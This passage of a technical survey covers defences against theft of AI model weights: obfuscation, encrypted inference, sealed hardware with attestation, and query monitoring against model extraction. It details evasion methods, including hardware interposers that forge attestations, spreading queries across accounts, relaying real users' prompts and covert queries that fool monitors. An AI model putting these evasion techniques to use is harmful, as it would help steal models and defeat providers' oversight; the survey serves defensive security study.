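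This is easy with unlimited time. As *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) explains, the obfuscator can search all circuits of the same size and output the first one, in alphabetical order, that computes the same function. Both toy models would then become the same circuit. The weaker goal is also more useful than it looks. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that an efficient obfuscator of this kind is equivalent to the best possible one, which hides everything any other obfuscator could hide.

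Garg and colleagues found the first candidate for an efficient method for scrambling programs in 2013, but "efficient" here only means that the overhead grows as a fixed power of the program's size. In one early line of constructions, a program of size s grew to about s^10.92, which later work reduced to s^5. A model with a billion weights needs a circuit with at least a billion parts, so even s^5 would be at least 10^45.

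Newer constructions grow much more slowly, but they are still unusable for a model. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) uses simple matrix products to replace one of the most computationally demanding steps, which earlier schemes repeated for every bit of input, but still describes the technique as "far from practical". Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte program. Four bits allow only 16 inputs, so a 16-row table could do the same job.

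PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of a research team supported by the Ethereum Foundation, sets a 2026 goal of at least 64 bits of input, enough for a three-token prompt at about 17 bits per token.

Even perfect obfuscation would protect only the weights. A customer running the program on their own premises could query it without the provider monitoring the queries. The program couldn't reliably limit the queries either, because the customer could restart it from a saved copy whenever it reached the limit.

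### What a secure protocol still reveals

Cryptographers define the security of a protocol by comparing it with an imaginary referee whom everyone trusts. In Zhu and colleagues' version, the referee receives the customer's input x and the provider's weights θ, calculates the model's answer f_θ(x), and gives it to the customer. The provider gets nothing:

(x, θ) → (f_θ(x), nothing).

A protocol is secure if a program called a simulator can convincingly fake everything a party sees, using only what that party would have had with the referee. In the multiplication example, B sent A the numbers 26 and 62. A simulator could replace these with any two random numbers, and A would not notice. So A learned nothing from B's messages that it could not have worked out without them. The definition usually allows the parties to learn some harmless facts, such as the model's architecture and the sizes of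 the messages.

The customer, however, is supposed to receive f_θ(x). Suppose a copyist has a method E that builds a copy of a model from n queries and their answers. The copyist can run the secure protocol n times and give the resulting n pairs to E. The copy is exactly as good as one made from an unencrypted service that returns the same answers. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because the copyist uses only the answers that the protocol is meant to deliver.

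Carlini and colleagues ended their 2020 paper on recovering the weights of small networks by criticising secure inference for relying on the assumption that a network's outputs don't reveal its weights. They wrote, "This assumption is false". They are right about any system whose designers promise to keep a model secret from its customers. The security proofs don't depend on the assumption, though, because they cover only what a party learns beyond its output. Dong and colleagues, for example, state that PUMA can't defend against attacks based on inference results.

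Part of the confusion may come from how the research is divided. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) analysed 120 studies of hosted language models in *From Models to Services*. They observe that research on encrypted inference assumes a curious provider, while research on model stealing treats the provider as the victim of a malicious user. A protocol can therefore protect completely against a curious provider without affecting a malicious user's ability to steal the model.

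Encryption can even help the copyist. Most of the homomorphic designs in the previous section give the customer the model's complete list of scores for each token, and a copyist can use these scores to recover the last layer. Kanpak and Unat's system avoids this because the server picks the token.

Encryption also prevents the provider from reading queries, which it might need to do to recognise someone trying to copy the model. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private inference may complicate monitoring. The provider could still check who is connecting, how they pay and how often they send queries.

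### Limiting, coarsening and counting the answers

The argument depends on the encrypted service returning the same answers as the ordinary one. A provider could instead use the protocol to compute a less informative function, such as a label without its probability. The customer would then provably learn only the label. This makes copying the model harder, but hiding the probabilities in an unencrypted service would give the same benefit. Zhou and colleagues likewise conclude from the attacks on OpenAI's models that the interface's design directly determines how well a model stays secret.

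Carlini and colleagues thought in 2020 that returning only labels would easily defeat their attack. Ito and colleagues have since recovered small networks from labels alone, but with more than 10,000 times as many queries per parameter. Coarser answers therefore work well when combined with a query limit, at least against someone who wants the exact weights of a small model. They are less useful for a chat assistant, whose customers pay for the full text of the reply. Someone copying the assistant can train on that text, and the provider can't make a program it has written much vaguer without making it less useful to every customer.

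The provider can count encrypted queries and limit them per account without reading them, because each query needs the servers' cooperation and often a new set of keys. Ma and colleagues recommend such limits, along with authenticated access and checks on the outputs at decryption. Those checks would reduce the customer's privacy if the provider carried them out.

The slowness of encrypted computation also limits attackers. At PUMA's speed, a 500-token reply would take about 23 hours, which would make an attack that needs millions of queries impossible. But honest customers would wait just as long, and a provider that wanted to limit queries could simply raise its prices.

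A per-account limit works only if the provider can tell when many accounts belong to the same copyist. The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which is fewer than many ordinary developers send.

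## Sealed hardware: trusted execution environments

In a trusted execution environment, the processor computes on the weights themselves, rather than on ciphertexts or shares, at close to its normal speed. It does this inside a region of memory sealed off from the machine's owner, and uses a key that never leaves the chip to encrypt whatever it writes there. Intel's SGX seals a single program in a region called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP seal a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

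### From attestation to decrypted weights

Before sending the weights, the model's owner has to check that the machine at the other end really is sealed hardware and is running the right program. Schlögl and Böhme (2020), in *eNNclave*, describe how this works with SGX:

1. The chip maker builds a unique private key into each processor and publishes the matching public key.
2. The model's owner writes the program that will run the model and sends it to the host or the customer. This program contains no secrets.
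3. The processor loads the program into sealed memory and measures it, which means computing a short fingerprint of its code. It also creates a new pair of keys that belongs to this program on this chip.
4. The processor signs the measurement and the new public key with its built-in private key. This signed statement is the attestation.
5. The owner checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the original program.
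6. If they match, the owner uses the new public key to encrypt the weights, or a key that unlocks them. Only the sealed program can decrypt the result.

An administrator who copies the weights file or inspects the sealed memory gets only ciphertext. If they change the program to print the weights, its measurement changes and the owner doesn't release the key. The same check works against a customer who runs the model on their own premises, provided the customer attacks only through software.

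Large language models also need GPUs, so the protection has to cover the GPU too. In NVIDIA's version, the owner checks one attestation from the processor and another from the GPU, and the two chips encrypt everything they send each other. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the H100 holds the weights unencrypted in its memory, and that the links between several H100s are also unencrypted. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

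The owner has to trust the chip maker instead of the host. Users of AMD's SEV-SNP rely on AMD to build chips without back doors, keep its root keys secret, write firmware without exploitable flaws and distribute authentic certificates (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). If the model runs on a sealed NVIDIA GPU, the owner has to trust both NVIDIA and the maker of the processor beside it, Intel or AMD, because NVIDIA's design inherits that processor's security assumptions (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

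Attestation also identifies the program without showing that it is free of bugs. If the owner's software has a flaw that lets customers read its memory, the attestation will still be valid. Attestation normally does not show where the machine is, either. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research into this weakness led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. In the attack, someone diverts a connection so that the sender checks a genuine server but encrypts data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

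### MLCapsule: a hosted service on the customer's machine

*MLCapsule*, a 2018 paper by Hanzlik, Zhang and colleagues that appeared at a conference in 2021, presented an early design that used enclaves to give on-premises customers the same limited access as customers of a hosted model. The design was meant to keep the customer's data on the customer's machine while keeping the weights secret and letting the provider charge per query.

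The customer downloads the enclave program and goes through attestation once. The provider then sends the weights, which the enclave encrypts with a key tied to the chip and stores on the customer's disk. From then on the customer can work offline. For each input, the enclave loads the encrypted weights of one layer, decrypts them, computes the layer's output and moves on to the next.

To enforce payment, the enclave counts queries and returns an error when the customer has used up their budget. A fresh enclave would start its count at zero, but it would have no weights, because the provider sends them to each customer only once. The customer could still try to restore an old copy of the enclave's stored state, in which the count was lower. SGX alone doesn't prevent this, so the design also needs a hardware counter that can't run backwards, or a group of machines that keep track of the latest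 state.

Hanzlik and colleagues measured individual layers on an ordinary Intel desktop processor. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, while a dense layer connects every input to every output.

| Layer | Ordinary time | Time in MLCapsule | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 64 × 224 × 224 | 66 ms | 80 ms | 1.2 times |
| Convolution, 512 × 14 × 14 | 13 ms | 30 ms | 2.3 times |
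| Dense, 256 × 256 | 0.02 ms | 0.23 ms | 12 times |
| Dense, 2,048 × 2,048 | 1.1 ms | 26.9 ms | 25 times |
| Dense, 4,096 × 4,096 | 4.6 ms | 96.8 ms | 21 times |

The difference probably comes mostly from decryption. The first convolutional layer in the table uses each decrypted weight at about 50,000 positions in the image, so decrypting it adds little to the running time. A dense layer uses each weight only once per input, and copying and decrypting a weight takes far longer than multiplying by it. Hanzlik and colleagues suspect that another cause is the compiler's ability to optimise ordinary code better than enclave code. With optimisation turned off, both versions were slower and the gap for dense layers shrank to a factor of about three.

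The customer can still copy the model through its answers, so MLCapsule monitors queries inside the enclave, where the customer can't switch the monitoring off. To defend against extraction, it uses PRADA, an existing method that keeps a set of the customer's queries and adds a new one only if it is far enough from the earlier ones. Honest queries make the set grow steadily, but the artificial queries of known attacks generally don't. With 3,000 stored queries, the comparison added about 35 milliseconds for small images, which made each answer 4 to 13.5 times slower. For larger photographs of traffic scenes, it added almost 2 seconds.

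Two defences with less overhead protect other secrets. The first is a classifier that recognises queries designed to reveal the model's architecture. In a test, it caught all 500 malicious inputs, blocked none of 500 benign ones, and added 0.8 milliseconds of delay. The attack did not disguise its queries, however, and Hanzlik and colleagues expect a better one to be much harder to detect.

The other defence hides whether a particular example was in the training data, which an attacker can often infer from unusually confident answers. The enclave mixes each list of probabilities P with the average frequencies T of the classes:

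P′ = (1 − cα) · P + cα · T,

where α is larger for more confident answers and c sets the overall strength. With two equally common classes and c = 0.5, an answer of 90% becomes about 79%. The label doesn't change, but a customer who needs accurate probabilities gets worse ones. In tests with c near 0.5, the attacker did little better than guessing.

These defences show an advantage of sealed hardware over homomorphic encryption. An enclave can inspect a query without revealing it to the provider, so monitoring doesn't compromise the customer's privacy. But each enclave receives only its own customer's queries, so someone copying the model could try to avoid detection by spreading queries across several licensed machines.

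### Why early enclaves could not hold large models

SGX on desktop processors reserved 128 megabytes of memory for all enclaves together, of which MLCapsule could use 90. A dense layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has 16.8 million weights, which take up 64 megabytes, and the encrypted copy takes up another 64. The layer therefore didn't fit and took a second to run. Hanzlik and colleagues reduced this to 97 milliseconds by decrypting the weights in 2-megabyte pieces.

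When an enclave runs out of memory, the processor encrypts some of its contents, moves them outside and later brings them back. Schlögl and Böhme put this at about 40,000 processor cycles for each 4-kilobyte page. Llama-3-8B takes up 16 gigabytes, or about 4 million pages. Moving them all in would take roughly 160 billion cycles, or 53 seconds at 3 gigahertz, and the processor would have to repeat this for every token the model generates. The enclave also had no access to a GPU.

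Newer server processors removed the size limit. Chrapek and colleagues ran the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 inside SGX on a 2023 Intel server chip, and it ran only 5 to 6% slower. But when a model ran across two processors, SGX's overhead rose to as much as 230%, largely because the system placed data in the wrong processor's memory. Intel is now abandoning SGX in favour of TDX, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

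### Sealing only part of a model

Before large enclaves were available, researchers tried sealing only the most important layers. Schlögl and Böhme's system, eNNclave, starts with a publicly available image or text model, keeps its early layers unchanged and retrains only the last few for the owner's task. The early layers are public, so the customer can run them at full speed outside the enclave, which holds only the retrained layers.

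For a model that recognises indoor scenes, this put 5 million of the 19 million parameters in the enclave. An answer took 1.3 seconds, 17 times as long as without protection, and more than half of that time was spent starting the enclave. A text classifier was 65 times slower, or 23 times if many texts shared one start-up. Keeping the early layers fixed also made the models less accurate for all customers, including honest ones, by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points for images and 1.5 for text.

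Schlögl and Böhme criticise MLCapsule for sealing each layer separately, because the data passes through unprotected memory between layers, where an attacker could study one layer at a time. If a dense layer with 4,096 inputs returns its weighted sums directly, the attacker can use the method from the earlier linear examples to recover all 16.8 million weights in 4,097 runs.

In eNNclave, data never leaves the enclave between the secret layers, which blocks this shortcut. But the customer knows the architecture and can still send any numbers to the first sealed layer. Ito and colleagues' attack on labels, from the section on copying, works under similar conditions but needed almost 400,000 queries per parameter. At that rate, 5 million parameters would take 2 trillion queries, or more than 60 years at a thousand a second. Copying the model's behaviour is a more realistic threat, since an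 attacker already has most of the model and only needs to train the last layers. Schlögl and Böhme leave measuring such attacks to future work.

*MazeNet* (Shanker, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) also sends secret layers outside the enclave, but hides them among fake ones. The owner splits the model into pieces, keeps some in enclaves and gives the others to a faster, unprotected server. Each outside piece contains extra units and layers with plausible but meaningless weights. The enclave stores a record of which outputs are real and discards the rest.

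Compared with running the whole model in an enclave, MazeNet answered up to 30 times as many queries per second and cut the delay for one image model from 3 seconds to 0.6 seconds. For another model, throughput only doubled and the delay didn't improve. The comparison also favours MazeNet because it ran on three desktop computers and a 36-core server, while the enclave-only version ran on one desktop. The fake layers required five to eight times as much arithmetic.

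The security argument rests on guessing. If an outside piece produces N blocks of output, a thief who picks a subset at random finds exactly the real ones with probability

1 / (2^N − 1).

For ten blocks, that is 1 in 1,023. But Shanker and colleagues tested no attack, and a thief need not guess at random. The host could change one block at a time and watch what the next enclave sends back to the unprotected server. If nothing changes, the block was fake, so ten such tests would show which of the ten blocks are real. MazeNet later recomputes a random sample of results, which might expose the tampering, but perhaps only after the host has identified the real blocks. The estimate also counts a nearly correct copy as a failure, although further training could repair it.

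### What sealing costs on current GPUs

Sealed GPUs have made these compromises largely unnecessary. The table shows how much throughput, in tokens per second, the same hardware loses in sealed mode.

| Measurement | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues, 2025 | one H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026 | one H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026 | one H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% |
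| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | four or eight B200s, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | one B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |

Chrapek's team is at ETH Zurich and used some hardware supplied by Intel. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) is by Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, a Mozilla subsidiary. They divide by the slower, sealed speed to get gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, which the table converts to match the other rows. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) is by Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in low overheads, although the paper also includes the unflattering results.

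Almost none of the cost comes from the GPU's arithmetic. The processor controls the GPU through a stream of small commands, and Asad and Grunseid found that encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each. In one test, a model needed about 185 commands for each round of new tokens:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

Sealing added 2.2 milliseconds to a round that took 4.5 milliseconds unsealed, making it about 50% longer. The added time stays the same when the server handles more requests at once, so if a larger batch makes the round last 15 milliseconds, sealing adds only 15%. Engineers can also have the processor send the commands together, which in a simplified test cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04. The losses of 34 to 39% in the table have a related cause. Standard software copies finished tokens back to the processor while the GPU works on the next ones, but in sealed mode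 the GPU had to wait. Changes to the software reduced the loss on a single GPU to under 1% in most tests.

On one GPU, longer prompts also make the fixed overhead proportionally smaller. The loss Chrapek and colleagues measured fell from 7.5% to 4.4% as prompts and batches grew, and *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

With several GPUs, the effect of prompt length on the loss depends on how they divide the work, because they must encrypt the data they exchange. In one arrangement, the GPUs shared the computation for every prompt, and the loss grew from 9% at 4,000 tokens to 14.5% at 32,000. In another, with a different model, each GPU did part of the computation only for its own prompts, and the loss fell from 11% to 2%. Longer replies reduce the loss because the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt. With prompts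 of 1,024 tokens, the loss was 14% for replies of 256 tokens and 1% to 4% for replies of 2,048.

Customers may notice the delay more than the lost capacity. In the Mozilla tests, sealing increased the wait for the first token by 22% with the smaller model and 28% with the larger one. The larger model also reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with 40 without sealing.

Sealing reduces throughput more when a provider keeps switching between models, because every load sends the weights through the encrypted connection. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, found that an unsealed H100 had 45 to 70% higher throughput than a sealed one in this situation, which means that sealing reduced throughput by 31 to 41%.

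Even these slowdowns are far smaller than that of homomorphic encryption, which multiplies the time to read a prompt by 3,000 to 20,000. A 17% loss of throughput means renting about 21% more GPUs, which costs the provider with a billion queries a year at 1 cent each an extra $2.1 million. If a stolen copy would cost it $100 million, sealing breaks even when it lowers the yearly chance of theft by just over 2 percentage points, ignoring the cost of the added delay.

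### Attacks on sealed memory

Server chips gained their large sealed memories by using simpler encryption. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel's older design for personal computers supported at most 512 megabytes, while the newer one supports a terabyte. In the newer design, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone who can watch the memory can recognise when a value repeats there. The chip also can't tell whether the data it reads back is the latest version.

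Since 2025, researchers have exploited these weaknesses with small devices that sit between a server's memory modules and its main circuit board.

| Attack | Published | Affected technology | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | under €50 |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | under $1,000 |
| DDRop | 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | low, according to its designers |

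KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says the device extracted sensitive data from protected cloud servers. Chuang and colleagues went further and recovered the keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can produce a valid attestation for a program that runs outside sealed memory. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting the attestation of a GPU in a different computer. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes a server lose some of the data it writes, so that it keeps using old contents. The attack can forge attestations on TDX, but it requires control of the server's software as well as the device (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

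If an attacker forges an attestation, the owner releases the weights to a machine that doesn't protect them. All three attacks need someone to open the server and install the device. A cloud company can make that difficult with guards, cameras and locked cages, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes machines in such data centres as more resistant. An on-premises customer can work on the server undisturbed for as long as they like, and the $1,000 of equipment is a small expense compared with a model worth millions.

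The chip makers replied that they had never promised protection against these attacks. Intel (2025) placed them outside the scope of its memory encryption and advised users to find out who physically controls the machines they trust. It added that an optional integrity check on newer chips gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept this position after TEE.fail. AMD announced no plans for a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that a software update couldn't change the encryption in existing chips.

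Some users have responded by checking the server's location or accepting only particular chips that they know are in secure buildings. A model owner can do the same with a cloud host. If the server is on the customer's premises, this helps only if a third party guards it.

Other attacks need no physical access, so they also threaten weights in a well-guarded data centre. *Mior* (2026) describes how a dishonest host can use software to read the memory of AMD's sealed virtual machines and forge their attestations. *SKYFALL* shows how to recover data from inside AMD processors, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of an older AMD generation. Chip makers treat software attacks as flaws to repair, but the model's owner depends on the chip makers to find and fix each flaw before a host exploits it.

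### Who runs models in sealed hardware

Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent H100s in sealed mode, and *πCreds* (2026) reports that many companies now offer language models in sealed environments. Meta uses these environments in Private Processing, which provides AI features in WhatsApp without giving Meta access to the messages. SC Media lists Private Processing among the systems affected by the diversion attack.

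Most of these services advertise customer privacy. The same hardware can protect a provider's weights from its cloud host, but only if the provider controls the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's 2025 paper describes a design for such a system but doesn't state that Claude runs on it.

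## Authentication: accounts, query monitoring and keys in the model

Sealed hardware doesn't stop a customer from copying the model through its answers, so the provider also has to decide whose queries to answer. It can check the customer's account, compare the queries with normal traffic, or train the model to give useful answers only to someone with a key.

### Checking the customer

A customer's software sends an API key, a long secret string, with every request. The key ties the request to an account, which can be required to have a verified owner, a valid payment card and a network address in a country the provider serves. The provider can also set a rate limit, which caps the account's requests or tokens per minute. These checks take almost no computation, so their main drawback is the inconvenience to honest customers.

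In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI told American AI companies to look for unusual prompts, accounts and networks, and to compare each account's usage with its subscription. Providers price a flat-rate subscription for one person, so an account that runs at its limit day and night probably serves a team or an automated program. The agencies also consider a new account suspicious if it immediately reaches its maximum usage or sends as much traffic as a large company. Some honest customers fit these descriptions too, such as a start-up on the day it launches a product.

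Resellers make all these signs harder to read. Copyists use both the grey-market resellers, which the advisory calls "transfer stations", and aggregators, which automatically hide details about their users. The provider sees the reseller's address and payment details, so the copyist passes the region check. The copyist's queries are also mixed with those of the reseller's other customers, who would all lose access if the provider closed the account. Shared subscriptions make legitimate users look suspicious, because a whole team looks like one very busy person.

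Some campaigns switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, a news article on the advisory, adds that they route requests through central systems and use software to remove identifying details. One provider may see only a small part of a campaign, so the agencies want model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to share what they find.

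Rate limits do little against someone with thousands of accounts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a campaign, apparently Moonshot's relay of its customers' requests to Claude, that used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to send almost 300,000 requests over ten days. If the accounts shared the requests equally, each sent fewer than six a day, and a limit low enough to stop them would be too low for any developer to work with.

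Closing accounts quickly is more effective. According to Khilar, Anthropic said in October 2026 that it often bans a distiller's account within two hours of the campaign's start. An account sending one request a minute would collect 120 answers in two hours. At that rate, the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February would have required about 133,000 accounts instead of 24,000. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that means the share of honest accounts it bans, a provider with 10 million honest customers could wrongly ban up to 10,000 of them.

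### Linking accounts by their timing

Banning one account is less effective if the provider can't find the others in the same campaign. In Khilar's earlier tests, an alarm based on the content of queries identified only 12 to 31% of a campaign's accounts. The new method finds more of them by using the times when each request arrives and its answer ends, which the provider already records.

The method works because of how copying software usually operates. A fixed number of programs, called workers, each send a request, wait for the answer and then send another. A separate piece of code, the dispatcher, chooses the account for each request. If eight workers share 40 accounts, individual accounts start and stop all the time, but the total number of requests in progress stays close to eight. Khilar measures this with the ratio

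R = Var(X₁ + … + X_M) / (Var(X₁) + … + Var(X_M)),

where Xᵢ is the number of requests in progress on account i, M is the number of accounts and Var is the variance over time.

If two accounts are each busy half the time, each has a variance of 0.25. When two unrelated people use them, the number of busy accounts is 0 for a quarter of the time, 1 for half of it and 2 for the remaining quarter. The variance of this number is 0.5, the sum of the two accounts' variances, so R is 1. When one worker alternates between the accounts without a pause, the number of busy accounts is always 1, so its variance and R are both 0.

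Khilar tested several such statistics on traffic from a real service, adding simulated campaigns to between 1,611 and 3,069 real accounts. Given 20% of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked the others within 20 minutes. For several common kinds of dispatcher, a randomly chosen campaign account ranked above a randomly chosen unrelated one 92 to 100% of the time. At 92%, about 240 of 3,000 unrelated accounts would rank above a typical campaign account, so the provider would need other evidence before banning anyone. The method did much worse without known campaign accounts, and a blind search for the simulated campaigns failed on the real service.

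A provider can also delay the end of randomly chosen answers on one account by a fraction of a second. If requests on a second account then tend to start late too, the same worker is probably using both.

Copyists can avoid detection by giving each worker its own account. This does not reduce their throughput if rate limits are loose, but it cut throughput to between 55 and 61% of normal when limits were tight and the copyist could run few requests at once. Rate limits are therefore more useful with timing checks than alone. But an honest company that spreads its work over several API keys produces the same pattern as a copying campaign, so when timing shows that accounts share software, the provider still has to find out why.

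### Comparing queries with normal traffic

Some detectors try to recognise copying from the content of the queries. PRADA (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), the monitor that MLCapsule's designers put inside their enclave, is an early example. It measures the distances between a customer's successive queries and raises an alarm if their distribution departs too far from a normal distribution, or bell curve. *D-ADD* (2025) explains that PRADA measures the fit with the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard check for normality.

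The test suits attacks that use artificial images. One early method starts with a few real images and makes new queries by raising or lowering every pixel by a tenth of its full range. For an image of 784 pixels, the distance between the old and new versions is

√784 × 0.1 = 2.8,

unless some pixels reach the end of their range. Honest customers' photographs don't produce thousands of nearly identical distances. Juuti and colleagues detected every earlier attack they tested, with no false alarms. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, instead trained a neural network to model the distribution of customers' queries. Their detector, VarDetect, raised an alarm for three types of attack, and for attackers who knew about it.

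PRADA detects artificial images among the queries, so a copyist can defeat it by sending ordinary photographs. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, point out that PRADA doesn't generalise to such attacks. Text queries are hard to screen for the same reason, since any single question from a copyist may look like an honest user's.

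Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore test 1,500 queries at a time. They turn each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists, and compare the batch with past honest traffic using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = S_normal + S_new − 2 · S_between.

S_normal and S_new are the average similarities between queries within each group, and S_between is the average similarity between queries in different groups. If the new batch is also normal, all three might be 0.5, and the result is zero. If the new queries are unusually alike, S_new might be 0.7 and S_between 0.4, which gives 0.5 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing batches of honest queries with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

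The tests covered 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic. The table includes two of the six older methods that Liu and colleagues adapted for comparison. One of these uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a query is from the centre of normal traffic.

| Attack queries in the batch | Alarms with MMD | Alarms with Mahalanobis distance | Alarms with PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
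| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

A billion queries a year fill about 667,000 batches. At these rates, MMD would raise about 2,000 false alarms a year, or five or six a day, which a small team could investigate. PRADA would raise more than 130 a day.

Real campaigns are harder to detect than those in the tests. In February's figures, the average account sent about 670 exchanges, less than half a batch, so the provider would have to combine queries from several accounts to fill one. Unless it already knew which accounts belonged together, attack queries could easily make up less than 5% of the batch. Most of the normal traffic in the tests also came from datasets for a single task, such as film reviews, whereas customers of a general chat assistant ask about almost everything.

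Monitoring can still make copying less productive. Khilar cites an experiment in which a small language model was trained on 3,000 questions and answers and then tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. How much the model's score improved depended on how well the person copying had disguised the questions.

| Questions sent | Gain on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Problems from a mathematics dataset | 10.4 points |
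| Half problems, half ordinary users' prompts | 7.6 points |
| Problems rewritten to sound like users | 4.4 points |
| Real users' prompts, selected to favour mathematics | 2.2 points |

The last kind is the hardest to detect for a given number of queries, but the model learned only about a fifth as much from it as from the undisguised problems. Someone copying a specialised skill must therefore either risk detection or collect many more answers. Someone copying general conversation loses less, because real users' prompts are the right training material for it.

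### When a copyist's queries look random

For some models, no efficient monitor can tell from the queries alone that someone is copying the model, if a widely used cryptographic assumption holds. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) shows how to construct queries that reveal the model to the sender but look like random inputs to everyone else. A monitor that allows honest customers to send random inputs must therefore allow these queries too.

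A toy model shows the idea. It takes four binary digits and returns 1 if the number of 1s in positions 1, 3 and 4 is odd, and 0 if it is even. The copyist wants to know whether position 1 matters, so the useful query is 1000. A monitor might notice a series of queries with a single 1, so the copyist first sends two random inputs, 0110 and 0011, and gets the answers 1 and 0. The copyist then adds all three strings digit by digit, without carrying:

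1000 + 0110 + 0011 = 1101.

The model's answer to 1101 is 0. In this model, the answer to a sum of inputs is the sum of their answers, again without carrying. The copyist can therefore work out, without sending 1000, that its answer is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so position 1 matters.

With only two earlier queries, the monitor could easily discover the sum. The real method uses much longer strings, combines a secret selection of earlier inputs, and flips a few digits at random. Finding the selection then requires solving a problem called learning parity with noise. Without the flipped digits, the monitor could find the selection by solving linear equations, but no efficient method is known for long strings with errors. A flipped digit can give the copyist a wrong answer, but only if it is in a position that affects the model.

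A copyist could learn the toy model from a few random queries, without this trick. The trick matters for models that are hard to learn from random examples. Canetti and Karchmer extend it to decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of tests to it. Single answers are no longer reliable in this case, so Canetti and Karchmer combine many answers statistically.

The result requires learning parity with noise to be hard. For decision trees, it must be hard even for algorithms that run much longer than the usual definition of "efficient" allows. The monitor must also be efficient, and honest queries must look like random binary digits. Lists of chemical features might look like that, but photographs don't, so a photo service could block images that look like television static without turning away honest users. The proof also doesn't cover language models.

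People who copy chat assistants can make their queries look legitimate more simply, by relaying requests from real customers. The Moonshot relay did this, so its requests contained nothing artificial for a monitor to detect. Neither approach hides the number of queries, the payment details or the timing, so account checks remain useful even where content monitoring fails.

### Charging suspicious customers in computing time

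A provider that can't tell who is copying its model can make suspicious queries require more computation from the customer. Dziedzic and colleagues ask each customer's computer to solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. The provider sends a string of characters, and the computer must find an ending to add so that the hash (a digital fingerprint) of the whole string starts with k zero bits. This takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The provider can check the solution with a single calculation.

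The difficulty depends on how much the customer's queries have revealed. Dziedzic and colleagues estimate this with differential privacy, a mathematical measure of how much an answer could depend on any one training example. The provider divides its training data into up to 250 parts and trains a separate model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers then vote on every query. The answer reveals little if nearly all of them agree, because no single part of the data had much influence on it, and reveals more if the vote is close.

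The calculation adds random noise to the vote counts and asks how likely the noise is to change the winner. With two possible labels, this probability is

P = ½ · erfc((n₁ − n₂) / 2σ),

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes, σ is the amount of noise and erfc is a standard function for the tail of a bell curve. If σ is 10, a vote of 150 to 100 gives a probability of about 0.02%, and a vote of 130 to 120 gives 24%. The second query therefore adds much more to the customer's privacy cost. Copyists' queries often split the teachers because they don't resemble the training data.

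The provider compares the customer's total privacy cost with the usual total for an honest customer who has sent the same number of queries. If the difference is x, the time needed to solve the puzzle should be proportional to 1.0075^x. The time therefore doubles with every 93 units of difference, which corresponds to adding one zero bit to the puzzle.

The table shows the results for a model that classifies the CIFAR-10 photographs. Times are totals for all queries.

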